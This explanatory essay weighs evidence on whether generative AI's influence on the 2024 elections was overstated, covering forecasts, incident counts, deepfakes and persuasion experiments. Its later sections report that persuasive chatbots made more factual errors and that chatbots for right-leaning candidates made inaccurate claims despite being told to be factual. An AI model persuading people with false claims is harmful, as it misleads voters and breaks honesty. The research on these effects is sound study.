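# Was generative AI's effect on the 2024 elections overstated?

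## What was predicted, what was concluded, and what could test it

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. It reached the general public with the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, little more than a year before an unusually busy election year. In 2024, more than 60 countries, home to about half of the world's people, held votes. Many officials, journalists and researchers warned that generative AI would fill those campaigns with convincing falsehoods. Most people who studied the elections afterwards concluded that AI had little effect on the results. Whether the warnings were overstated depends on what they predicted, and on whether anyone could have detected an effect if it had occurred.

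### Terms

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, audio recording or video of something that did not happen. A cheap fake is genuine footage that someone has made misleading without AI, by cutting it, slowing it down or giving it a false caption. Misinformation is false information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. An influence operation is an organised and usually concealed effort to shape opinion in a target population. Its organisers may use deepfakes, or they may hire actors for a staged video.

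AI-made content has no clear boundary. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, point out that social media platforms now offer AI tools for small jobs such as turning text into speech, so a truthful post can have AI-made parts. In Argentina's 2023 election, both main candidates used AI to make memes that flattered themselves or mocked their opponent, and hardly anyone would have mistaken these for real footage. Counting every use of AI will therefore give a far higher total than counting only deceptive deepfakes.

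### The warnings

*The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), published by the World Economic Forum in January 2024, ranked misinformation and disinformation first among 34 global risks for the next two years. The Forum had surveyed 1,490 experts in September and October 2023, who scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7. False information averaged 4.7, and war between states, in fifth place, averaged 4.2. Because the experts scored how bad the impact would be, the ranking doesn't show how likely each risk was. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" was a separate risk, ranked 29th on the same list. The Forum also defined misinformation as false information that shifts public opinion "in a significant way" towards distrust, so the definition already assumed a significant effect.

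The Forum did ask one question about likelihood in 2024. Respondents could pick up to five risks as most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale that year, and 53 percent picked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation, second to extreme weather at 66 percent. That is a kind of forecast, but of a global crisis rather than a changed election result. The Forum separately polled business leaders about their own countries, and they ranked false information first in India but sixth in the United States and eleventh in the United Kingdom.

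The World Economic Forum described some harms as possible and predicted others. It said false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" and "may undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments". In the same chapters, it said synthetic content "will manipulate individuals, damage economies and fracture societies". Its strongest wording about elections appeared in a companion article, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), which said false information "will present one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process".

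The difference matters because only a forecast can be overstated. A quiet election doesn't contradict the claim that AI may disrupt it, although ranking that risk first can still lead readers to expect the worst. The sentences with "will" are forecasts, but loose ones, because they give no size for the effect and cover a two-year period that ran into 2026.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 86 percent of 1,345 AI researchers surveyed thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. That was the highest share for any of eleven scenarios, followed by 79 percent for manipulation of large-scale public opinion. But the question was about the next thirty years. According to the paper, the answers don't show whether respondents thought a scenario especially likely or only especially disastrous, and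 expertise in AI is not known to bring skill at forecasting. Only 15 percent of the people contacted took part. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers were worried, but it reveals very little about what they expected in 2024.

The starkest language came from public figures and the press. Simon and Altay collect several examples: the journalist Maria Ressa on a "tech-enabled Armageddon", a *Washington Post* article on how "elections get screwed up", and a speaker at an Aspen Digital event who said anybody not worried was "not paying attention". Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, likened AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb", according to the Munich Security Conference (2024). If these are forecasts, they are of something enormous, and the events of 2024 can count against them. Plenty of commentary was more guarded than its reputation suggests. For example,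 a 2023 opinion piece in *The Hill* that used the phrase "disinformation nightmare" had the word "could" in its headline.

Some researchers had predicted the opposite. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, 2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also predicted that there would be no misinformation apocalypse. They reasoned, as they recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce but no easier to distribute. An essay from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that many of the fears were overblown but that AI might still change the media landscape in ways that did real harm.

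The sceptics deserve credit for making their forecast early, when the opposite view was popular. It is less clear how much their success supports their theory, because a forecast of "no apocalypse" comes true whether AI has no effect or a modest effect that nobody can detect.

### The verdicts

The conclusions that followed are more qualified than the headlines about them. Sam Stockwell is a researcher at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, he told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that CETaS had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-made falsehoods "meaningfully impacted" election results across 2024. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes an earlier CETaS finding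 of "no evidence" that such material had "measurably altered" a result in places from the UK and the European Union to Taiwan and India. Because of the words "conclusive", "meaningfully" and "measurably", both statements are compatible with an effect too small to measure.

Simon and Altay went further in July 2025, writing that AI's influence on election outcomes "has been overestimated". They hold that current evidence "rules out strong, measurable effects" but not subtler ones, and they ask for much better data before anyone draws firm conclusions. Their claim compares the effect people expected with the effect that occurred. Hardly any of the warnings included a number, so the comparison works well for predictions of an "Armageddon" but poorly for warnings about what "may" happen. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, Simon and Altay were also assessing a prediction of their own. That is a reason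 to examine the evidence for their conclusions, though not to dismiss them.

Others reached similar conclusions, also with limits. In October 2024, before the US presidential vote, the Munich Security Conference called the impact so far "negligible". After the vote, the political scientist Daniel Schiff told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that there had been no massive last-minute campaign to mislead voters about polling places (Tuquero 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). He said misinformation of that kind was "unlikely to have been the determinative factor in at least the presidential election", a tentative judgment about one type of falsehood in one contest.

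### Amount, votes and other harm

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: how much AI content there was, whether it changed votes or results, and whether it did some other kind of harm. Tuquero's statement that the "anticipated avalanche" of AI misinformation never came is about amount. Jourová's comparison to a bomb is about consequences. The Forum's phrase "disrupt electoral processes" could mean almost anything from large numbers of fakes to a disputed result.

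Stockwell attributes the lack of effect on results partly to AI falsehoods being fewer than other kinds, and partly to their audience, which often already agreed with them. Less content means fewer chances to persuade, but researchers disagree about how complete the counts are, and a count doesn't measure how many people the content reached. One recording heard by a million people can matter more than a thousand that nobody plays. AI could also have changed votes without changing a result, for example by swaying several thousand people in a state that one candidate won by half a million votes.

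Generative AI can do harm without changing any votes, so a person can fully accept the CETaS verdict on election results and still think 2024 went badly in other ways. Stockwell lists voters' confusion about whether election material was authentic, as well as deepfake pornography of female British politicians, several of whom described their distress. Such attacks may put women off standing for office. In another British case, people accused a real candidate of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited, and he received abuse for it. Talk about AI fakes contributed to that harm, as did the apparent editing of the photograph.

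### Why nobody measured the effect on a result

To know how generative AI affected an election, one would have to compare it with the same election, with the same candidates and economy, but without generative AI. Nobody can observe the version without AI because each election happens only once, and no country or state was free of generative AI in 2024 to serve as a comparison group.

Comparing 2024 with the previous election can't isolate AI's effect, because much else changed in between. Comparing places with more and less AI content is also unreliable, because propagandists target places where the race is close or the public is already divided. For example, two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording circulated in which a leading pro-European politician seemed to discuss rigging the vote, and his party then lost. Simon and Altay argue that distrust of institutions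 and pro-Russian sentiment probably explain both why the recording spread and why the pro-Russian side won. If they are right, the recording would have spread and the party would have lost even if the recording had changed nobody's vote.

Random assignment would solve this problem, at least for individuals. Before the 2020 US election, researchers removed political advertisements from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks and compared those users with others. A similar experiment on AI content would need a reliable way to recognise such content. It would also need the platforms' cooperation at a time when, as Simon and Altay complain, independent researchers are losing access to platform data. It would still miss content that reaches people indirectly, through friends or television. And because the ballot is secret, researchers usually have to rely on what people say about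 their vote.

So the verdicts rest on indirect evidence, such as comparisons of election results with polls. The Munich Security Conference finds "no clear signs" in such comparisons that AI has swung an election. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the polls would probably have been noticeably wrong.

### Wisconsin as a test of the polls

Wisconsin had the narrowest percentage margin of any state in the US presidential election of 2024. In the official count Donald Trump received 1,697,626 votes and Kamala Harris 1,668,229, out of 3,422,918 cast for president. The margin was 29,397 votes, or 0.86 percent. A voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, which moves the margin by two, so 14,699 switchers would have reversed the result:

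14,699 ÷ 3,422,918 ≈ 0.43 percent, or about one voter in 233.

Reversing the result in Wisconsin would have taken twice as many Trump voters staying home as switching to Harris. To win the presidency, Harris also needed Michigan and Pennsylvania. Reversing all three states would have taken about 115,000 switchers, or about 0.7 percent of the votes in those states.

Polls are not accurate enough to detect an effect just large enough to flip Wisconsin, where the margin was 0.86 points. In a close race, a poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points on the lead, so chance alone can put it 6 points off. Averaging ten such polls reduces that error to about 2 points, but it does not remove errors that the polls share, such as a wrong guess about who will turn out. The American Association for Public Opinion Research found that state presidential polls in the last two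 weeks of the 2020 campaign missed the margin by 5.1 points on average, though that was an unusually bad year.

An election result that matches the polls is strong evidence against a large last-minute AI effect but very weak evidence against a small one. Suppose that errors in a state's polling average follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the result lands exactly where the polls put it. That result is about 260 times less likely if AI moved the margin by 10 points at the last moment than if AI had no effect. If AI moved the margin by 0.86 points, just enough to flip Wisconsin, the result is 0.96 times as likely as with no effect. Someone who started out undecided between no effect and a 10-point effect would end up more than 99 percent sure of no effect, while someone undecided between no effect and a 0.86-point effect would end up only 51 percent sure.

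Results from many countries strengthen the case against large effects, because polling errors in the opposite direction would have had to cancel out a large effect repeatedly. They are much weaker evidence against small effects, especially if AI helped different sides in different places. Comparing results with the final polls can also detect only late changes, because those polls would already reflect any shift in opinion that AI content had caused over the preceding months.

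None of this makes a small but decisive effect probable. The 14,699 switchers are a net figure, after subtracting anyone AI content pushed the other way. If one in every hundred people who saw such content had switched from Trump to Harris, about 1.5 million Wisconsin voters would have had to see it, 43 percent of those who voted. At one in a thousand, the number would have been more than four times the state's turnout. Polls are nearly useless for detecting effects of this size, so the answer depends on how many people AI content reached and how often it changed someone's mind.

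## What was counted and traced in the 2024 elections

Several teams tried to find out how much AI content circulated in 2024, and a few traced how it spread. Most compiled incident databases, which are lists of known cases of AI use in elections, taken from news reports, submissions or the teams' own searches. These lists are good evidence of what people did with AI in the cases that came to light, but they don't reliably measure the total.

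### Kapoor and Narayanan's 78 cases

In their December 2024 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED*'s database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. For each case, they asked whether anyone had meant to deceive. They counted a fake recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not parody, a campaign's open use of AI, or a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question.

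Of the 78 cases, 39 were deceptive and 39 were not. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians. Without those, 39 of 74 cases, or 53 percent, were non-deceptive. Kapoor and Narayanan first wrote that most AI use was not deceptive, but later corrected this to the figures given here. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, they apparently did so to improve the material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to talk to voters.

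Non-deceptive uses of AI can still affect votes. In Indonesia, AI-made cartoon avatars gave a likable image to Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, who won the presidency. The cartoons may have helped him even though nobody would mistake them for photographs. A parody can also become deceptive when someone shares it without saying what it is, as Elon Musk did with a fake video of Kamala Harris, according to Gilbert + Tobin. In *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026) sort the cases from two tracking projects into practices such as informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming and defaming, rather than into two categories.

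Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost a few hundred dollars at most to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. *WIRED* had wrongly listed one video in the database as AI-generated when it had used a hired actor.

### The Biden robocall

The best-known deepfake of the US campaign is a good test of that estimate because the people involved disclosed what they paid. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on January 23, 2024, thousands of voters received an automated phone call in a voice like President Biden's. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that prosecutors took the message to mean that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November.

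The political consultant Steve Kramer organised the calls. Fortune (2024) reported that he paid a New Orleans magician $150 for the recording, which the magician said took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that every voter heard the same recording, so a voice impersonator could have made it about as easily. Even if an impersonator had charged $500, AI would have saved Kramer only $350.

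That saving was trivial compared with the risk Kramer took. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, fined him $6 million. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) rests on a law against falsified caller identification, which applies whether or not the voice is real. Starks notes in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024) that the calls seemed to come from the phone number of a New Hampshire political operative. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

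So the estimate holds for this case, and AI's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do, looks small. But the estimate is for one item at a time. A set of 1,000 different recordings, each tailored to a neighbourhood, would cost $1,000 at the magician's $1 apiece and $200,000 at an impersonator's $200 apiece. An impersonator may also refuse the job or report it.

The call's effect on turnout is unknown. Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed to Biden's easy win as a write-in candidate. That is a weak argument, because Biden could have won easily even if the call had kept hundreds of his supporters at home. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that many people would believe the president was phoning to ask them not to vote. They are probably right, but comparing turnout among people who got the call with turnout among similar people who did not would provide much better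 evidence.

### Deepfakes against cheap fakes

If AI makes each falsehood only slightly easier to produce, most falsehoods should still come from older methods, and fact-checkers' records fit that prediction. According to the News Literacy Project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*, only 6 percent (about 56) of 941 false items about the US presidential election involved AI. The most common tactic, used in 147 items, was to assert something false without evidence.

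Kapoor and Narayanan report that the same project recorded seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-made items. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one, and one Indian fact-checking organisation reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave an even lower figure. Tuquero quotes the company's statement that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. As worded, the figure is a share of misinformation on every subject, so AI's share of political misinformation could be higher.

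All these counts depend on someone recognising AI. For AI items to equal the rest of the News Literacy Project's list, its staff would have to have missed nearly 15 AI items for each one they found, while missing nothing else. They are unlikely to have missed that many images and videos. Text is easier to miss because a false post written by a chatbot reads like any other, so AI may have written some of the 147 bare assertions.

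### How many elections had AI cases

CETaS published its first count in May 2024. Its researchers found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections (Horton, 2024, *Time running out to counter AI threats before election*). An event page from King's College London shows that the 112 included elections still to come in 2024, so the count of 19 could only rise.

CETaS looked for individual falsehoods that had spread widely. It found 16 confirmed viral cases in the UK general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Gilbert + Tobin reports that CETaS found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" in the US campaign.

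Two later counts found AI in a larger share of elections. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) lists 102 reported cases of hostile AI use in 41 elections across 2023 and 2024. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research organisation based in Switzerland, examined 215 incidents for *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) and found at least one in 80 percent of the countries it studied.

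| Count | Elections covered | What qualified | Share with a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CETaS, as reported by Horton | 112 national elections, held since January 2023 or due in 2024 | AI-enabled interference | 17% |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | 151 elections in 2023 and 2024, with the European Parliament vote counted as 27 | Hostile use: disinformation, automated accounts, harassment | 27% |
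| IPIE | 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024 | Any reported political use | 80% |

The gap between 17 and 80 percent comes largely from what each team counted. The IPIE included open and helpful uses of AI, and it counted a country in the 80 percent if it had at least one incident. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, which draws on the IPIE's paper, reports that India and the United States had 30 incidents each, while countries such as Finland and Panama had very few. It wrongly describes all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation, although it notes that 38 percent of those involving national parties and candidates were beneficial.

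The use of AI-made disinformation grew. The Canadian analysts found it in 14 percent of elections in 2023 and 27 percent in 2024. Part of that rise may reflect closer attention from journalists and researchers, who had been expecting deepfakes for months.

The IPIE's most alarming figure, that 69 percent of incidents had a harmful role in the election, appears to classify how media reports presented the incidents rather than measure harm. The technical paper's summary uses the phrase "described as" harmful. In the accompanying press release, the IPIE (2025) uses both "cataloged" and "portrayed", and explains that it built the database from global media coverage. Inga Trauthig, who led the analysis, says in the release that the impact of generative AI on particular elections "remains difficult to measure". The 69 percent therefore doesn't contradict CETaS's verdict on results, because a news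 report may fairly describe a deepfake as harmful even if it changed no votes.

### How the fakes spread

CETaS also commissioned an analysis of how three of the most prominent US deepfakes spread, including the Harris parody and a video that seemed to show a Secret Service agent smirking during the assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Gilbert + Tobin report that the ten most influential accounts sharing the Harris video all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans who had shared misleading content before and showed no signs of being bots. The video peaked after Musk shared it. Of the ten most influential accounts spreading the Secret Service video, three belonged to news organisations and one to fact-checkers, who brought it to more people even though they correctly called it fake.

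These findings support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that distribution is the bottleneck, because a fake needed a person or an outlet with a large audience to spread it. But the sample is tiny, and CETaS chose deepfakes that were already famous. To learn why some fakes spread, researchers would also have to trace fakes that nobody shared.

Evidence from foreign influence operations fills part of that gap. Doppelganger, a Russian network that imitated news sites such as *Der Spiegel* and wrote articles with AI, had 700 fake websites. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security cites a German intelligence estimate that they drew 800,000 views between November 2023 and August 2024, or about 1,100 per site. A Russian deepfake of a man accusing the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz of abuse got significant attention only after influential American commentators took it up. *Election Security Update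 as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, concludes that AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign operations but had not revolutionised them.

CETaS inferred that the US deepfakes mostly strengthened views that people already held. That is plausible, given who shared them, but data on sharing can't show what viewers thought. Survey answers are no better as evidence, because people are poor judges of what influences them. Gilbert + Tobin mention a survey in which 48 percent of US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate, but some of them may have meant only that a fake had confirmed their choice.

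### What the lists leave out

Scott Babwah Brennen, Zeve Sanderson and Cristina de la Puerta of New York University tried to build a better list, an archive covering the full range of AI use in US campaigns, including state and local ones, and concluded that nobody could. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (2025) describes how they worked with the main association of American political consultants so that campaigns could submit their own material. Very few did, perhaps because voters dislike AI in politics.

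Research assistants then searched the public advertising archives of Meta and Google by hand for a small grey label reading "digitally created". The companies leave this label out of the data that researchers can download, so nobody can filter for it. After months of work the team had 71 examples, many of which the national press had already covered. A team at Purdue University that also counted posts by ordinary users had just under 500 examples going back to 2017. Brennen and colleagues consider even that collection nowhere near representative.

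The lists are biased as well as small, because a case enters one only if someone notices it, recognises the AI and reports it. That favours national politicians, English-speaking countries and fakes strange enough to make news over local races, private messages and fakes convincing enough to pass as real. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that *WIRED*'s database may be missing many entries, but note that other trackers found similar totals, such as the German Marshall Fund's 133. The similar totals are little reassurance if the trackers relied on the same news coverage, because they would then share the same gaps.

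Brennen and colleagues suggest that platforms add a field to their advertising data to show whether an ad used AI. This would help a lot with paid advertising, but the labels would depend partly on advertisers' honesty, and ordinary posts would still be missing. Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, also wants researchers to have better access to platform data, although CETaS reached a much more reassuring verdict than the New York University team.

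The objection rules out some conclusions, but not all. Nobody can infer the total amount of AI content from these lists. The proportions are also unreliable. Half of *WIRED*'s cases were non-deceptive, but the share among all uses of AI could be far higher or lower. Tuquero adds that companies took unusual precautions in 2024. Meta and OpenAI said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of US candidates, so a low count doesn't show what people would have made without those limits.

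Missing cases can only raise a minimum figure, so the IPIE's finding that AI was used in at least 80 percent of the countries studied is safer than any claim about how rare AI was. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimate also holds, but only for the fakes in the database. The absence of a famous deepfake that plainly decided a national election is also a safe finding, because a fake seen by millions of voters would be hard for journalists and rival campaigns to miss, though they could easily miss thousands of small, well-targeted ones.

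### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the strongest possible exception. On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, led the first round of the presidential election with about 23 percent of the vote. On December 6, two days before the planned runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. In most countries the results matched the polls, which is evidence against a large last-minute effect from AI, but that argument doesn't apply to Romania because its polls were badly wrong.

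In its ruling, the Court referred to non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, along with undeclared campaign funding. But the intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified dealt mainly with coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers. "Artificial intelligence" could also refer to the algorithm TikTok uses to select videos, which is not generative AI.

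The case is good evidence that officials thought a concealed social media campaign had made the election unfair, but weak evidence about generative AI, because the Court mentioned AI without separating the effect of AI-made content from that of the influencers, the money or the algorithm. The annulment also doesn't show how many votes the campaign changed. Georgescu may have owed his result to the TikTok campaign, to anger at the established parties that pollsters had missed, or to both.

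### Harm that does not depend on votes

The clearest harm of 2024 was to women in politics. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found deepfakes used to harass or intimidate politicians in at least 6 of the 151 elections it examined. All of these deepfakes were sexual, and most of the targets were women or LGBTQ people. In June 2024 British media reported 400 digitally altered pornographic pictures of more than 30 prominent women politicians. International IDEA's *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity* describes similar attacks on women and LGBTQ candidates in Brazil and Mexico.

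Most of the usual reasons not to worry about AI fakes don't apply to these images. They can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows they are fake. Making them with image-editing software took skill and time, but AI lets almost anyone make them in bulk. Kapoor and Narayanan list non-consensual images among AI's real dangers and limit their own argument to political misinformation. The Canadian analysts think someone likely released such material at least once to sabotage a candidate's campaign. They also conclude that it deters its targets from taking part in politics, though they give no figure for how many women withdrew or chose not to stand.

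Doubt about genuine material is harder to assess. CETaS's reports of confused voters don't show how common the confusion was. There are many examples of people calling real footage fake. The News Literacy Project's *Track the trends* describes social media accounts that dismissed real photographs as AI creations, including pictures of large crowds at Harris's rallies and one of Walz's second cousins supporting Trump. Others claimed Biden's televised address on leaving the race was fake because his skin looked an odd colour.

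Politicians can exploit such doubt by dismissing genuine evidence as an AI fake, and the benefit of doing so is called the liar's dividend. Tuquero gives several examples of politicians trying this. Trump said that a video montage of his gaffes was AI-generated, and he made the same claim about a crowd of Harris supporters. When CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had posted offensive comments on a pornography forum, he blamed AI. Robinson lost heavily, but he might have lost by more if he had admitted posting them.

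In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories misinformation. They showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real misconduct by politicians, followed by invented responses from the politicians. When the evidence was a written report, the false claim won back some support and worked better than an apology or silence. It largely failed when the evidence was a video. The result suggests that most people still trusted video in 2024. As AI video becomes more convincing, that trust may weaken, and the same denial could work against genuine footage.

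## What experiments show about moving voters

Randomised experiments can show how many people changed their minds, which counts of deepfakes can't. Experiments on ordinary campaigning have found very little effect on votes in general elections. Newer experiments with AI chatbots have found much larger effects on opinion, but mostly among people the researchers paid to talk to the chatbots.

### Why more content need not mean more influence

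Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023, on theoretical grounds, that generative AI's effects would be small because demand limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already held more false political stories than anyone could read. Most people pay little attention to politics and get their news from familiar outlets, while a small group looks for stories that suit its views and consumes most of the falsehoods. Someone who reads ten political posts a day will still read about ten if AI doubles the number available.

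Kapoor and Narayanan argued that making content more cheaply doesn't bring it an audience. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach usually matters more than persuasiveness, because popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

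This is a good argument against fearing the sheer volume of AI content, but it doesn't rule out AI content that holds attention better than what it replaces or persuades a larger share of its readers.

### What campaigns achieve in the field

Professional campaigns struggle to change votes even with money, data and a paid-for audience. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted real voters in their ordinary lives. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in a general election. Contact long before election day sometimes persuaded voters, but the effect faded. Campaigns did better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

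Minali Aggarwal and colleagues reported a much larger trial in 2023. It covered about two million persuadable voters in five closely fought states during the 2020 presidential race. For eight months, an $8.9 million programme showed some of them social media advertisements against Trump. Average turnout didn't change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, although the fall could easily be due to chance. Even if the advertisements had had these effects on every voter in Wisconsin, with equal numbers leaning each way, they would not have closed the state's 2024 margin. The trial measured turnout from public records, so it can't show whether anyone switched candidates.

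Given these results, AI-made posts and videos are unlikely to have a large effect on a presidential race, since they compete with advertising for the same attention. The results are weaker evidence against a large effect in primaries and local contests, which the incident databases also cover worst.

### Messages tailored to the individual

AI might move more voters through microtargeting, which means fitting a political message to the recipient's traits. A language model can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether this tailoring makes messages more persuasive. They asked participants about their background and politics, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 use the answers to write a message of about 200 words on one of four policy issues.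 Other participants read a generic message, or one tailored to traits they did not have.

The tailored messages raised agreement by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20. That difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.226), so the experiment provides no evidence that tailoring helped. Tailoring to nine traits worked no better than tailoring to one. In a separate experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2025), neither personalised messages nor interactive chats changed attitudes more than a single generic message, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026).

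Hackenburg and Margetts tried only one model and one way of prompting it, and a later model might be better at tailoring messages to a particular reader. Their generic messages were also quite persuasive. The experiment is evidence against a special danger from personalised propaganda, but it doesn't show that AI-written text is unpersuasive when people read it.

### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

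The most direct evidence that AI can move voters comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*. Before the 2024 US election, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Each exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot about policy or the candidates' personalities, and rated their preference on a 100-point scale before and after.

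The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), chatbots moved opponents of their candidate by about 10 points. Opinions of Trump and Harris were probably firmer after years of publicity. An experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced shifts of at least 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the US effect remained a month later, which would reduce a 3.9-point shift to 1.3 points.

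The 3.9-point shift is a change in the average on a scale from 0 (complete preference for Harris) to 100 (complete preference for Trump), so it doesn't mean that 3.9 percent of the vote moved. Suppose 100 Trump voters all start at 90. If a chatbot moves all of them to 86, the average falls by 4 points and they all still prefer Trump. If it moves only eight of them, to 40, the average falls by the same amount, but those eight now prefer Harris. One of *Nature*'s referees raised this problem in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* and asked how many participants had crossed the midpoint.

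Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election took place that day, a more useful measure that is reported in the paper's supplement. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.06 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The pro-Trump chatbot raised support for Trump by 2.22 points on the same comparison. The equivalent figures were 8.43 and 9.81 points for the two main candidates in Canada, and 9.48 and 6.25 points in Poland.

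Each of these figures combines the effects of two opposing chatbots. Comparing the American answers before and after the conversation gives smaller gains, of 2.13 points for Harris and 1.41 for Trump. The analysis of vote choice was also exploratory, and it relied on how people said they would vote when asked minutes after the conversation.

Still, a two-point gain is large by the standards of political campaigns. The difficulty is holding enough conversations to change a result. If the 2.13-point gain had lasted until election day, Harris would have needed about 1.4 million conversations in Wisconsin to overturn Trump's margin, or about 700,000 if every vote she gained had come from Trump. If only a third of the gain had lasted, those numbers would triple, and the higher one would exceed the number of people who voted in the state.

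### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), published in *Science* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, compared 19 language models in more than 91,000 conversations with nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues. As Vargiu and Nai summarise it, each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. Further training aimed at persuasion mattered more, making some models up to 50 percent more effective. Combining every technique produced an estimated shift of 16 points on average, and 26 among people who initially disagreed.

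The most persuasive chatbots filled their messages with information, and they also made the most factual errors. In Lin's experiments, too, supplying facts was one of the best predictors of persuasion. When the researchers told the chatbot supporting Canadian Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on vote choice fell from 7.20 points to 2.46. Chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though they had been instructed to be factual.

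Later work suggests that readers don't penalise the errors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relation between the share of a partner's claims that were false and whether participants thought the partner had made things up. Their main experiments compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters with cash incentives and about eight hours of paid research. AI moved opinion on British policy issues by 4.6 points more than the debaters. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters they had since coached.

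Telling a chatbot to rely on information does not always make it more persuasive. That instruction worked best in the *Science* experiments, but Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found no overall benefit from it in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. It made Anthropic's Claude models more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5. What makes chatbots persuasive may therefore depend on the model, although all these experiments found that chatbots can change opinions.

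The persuasive effects mostly faded over time. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

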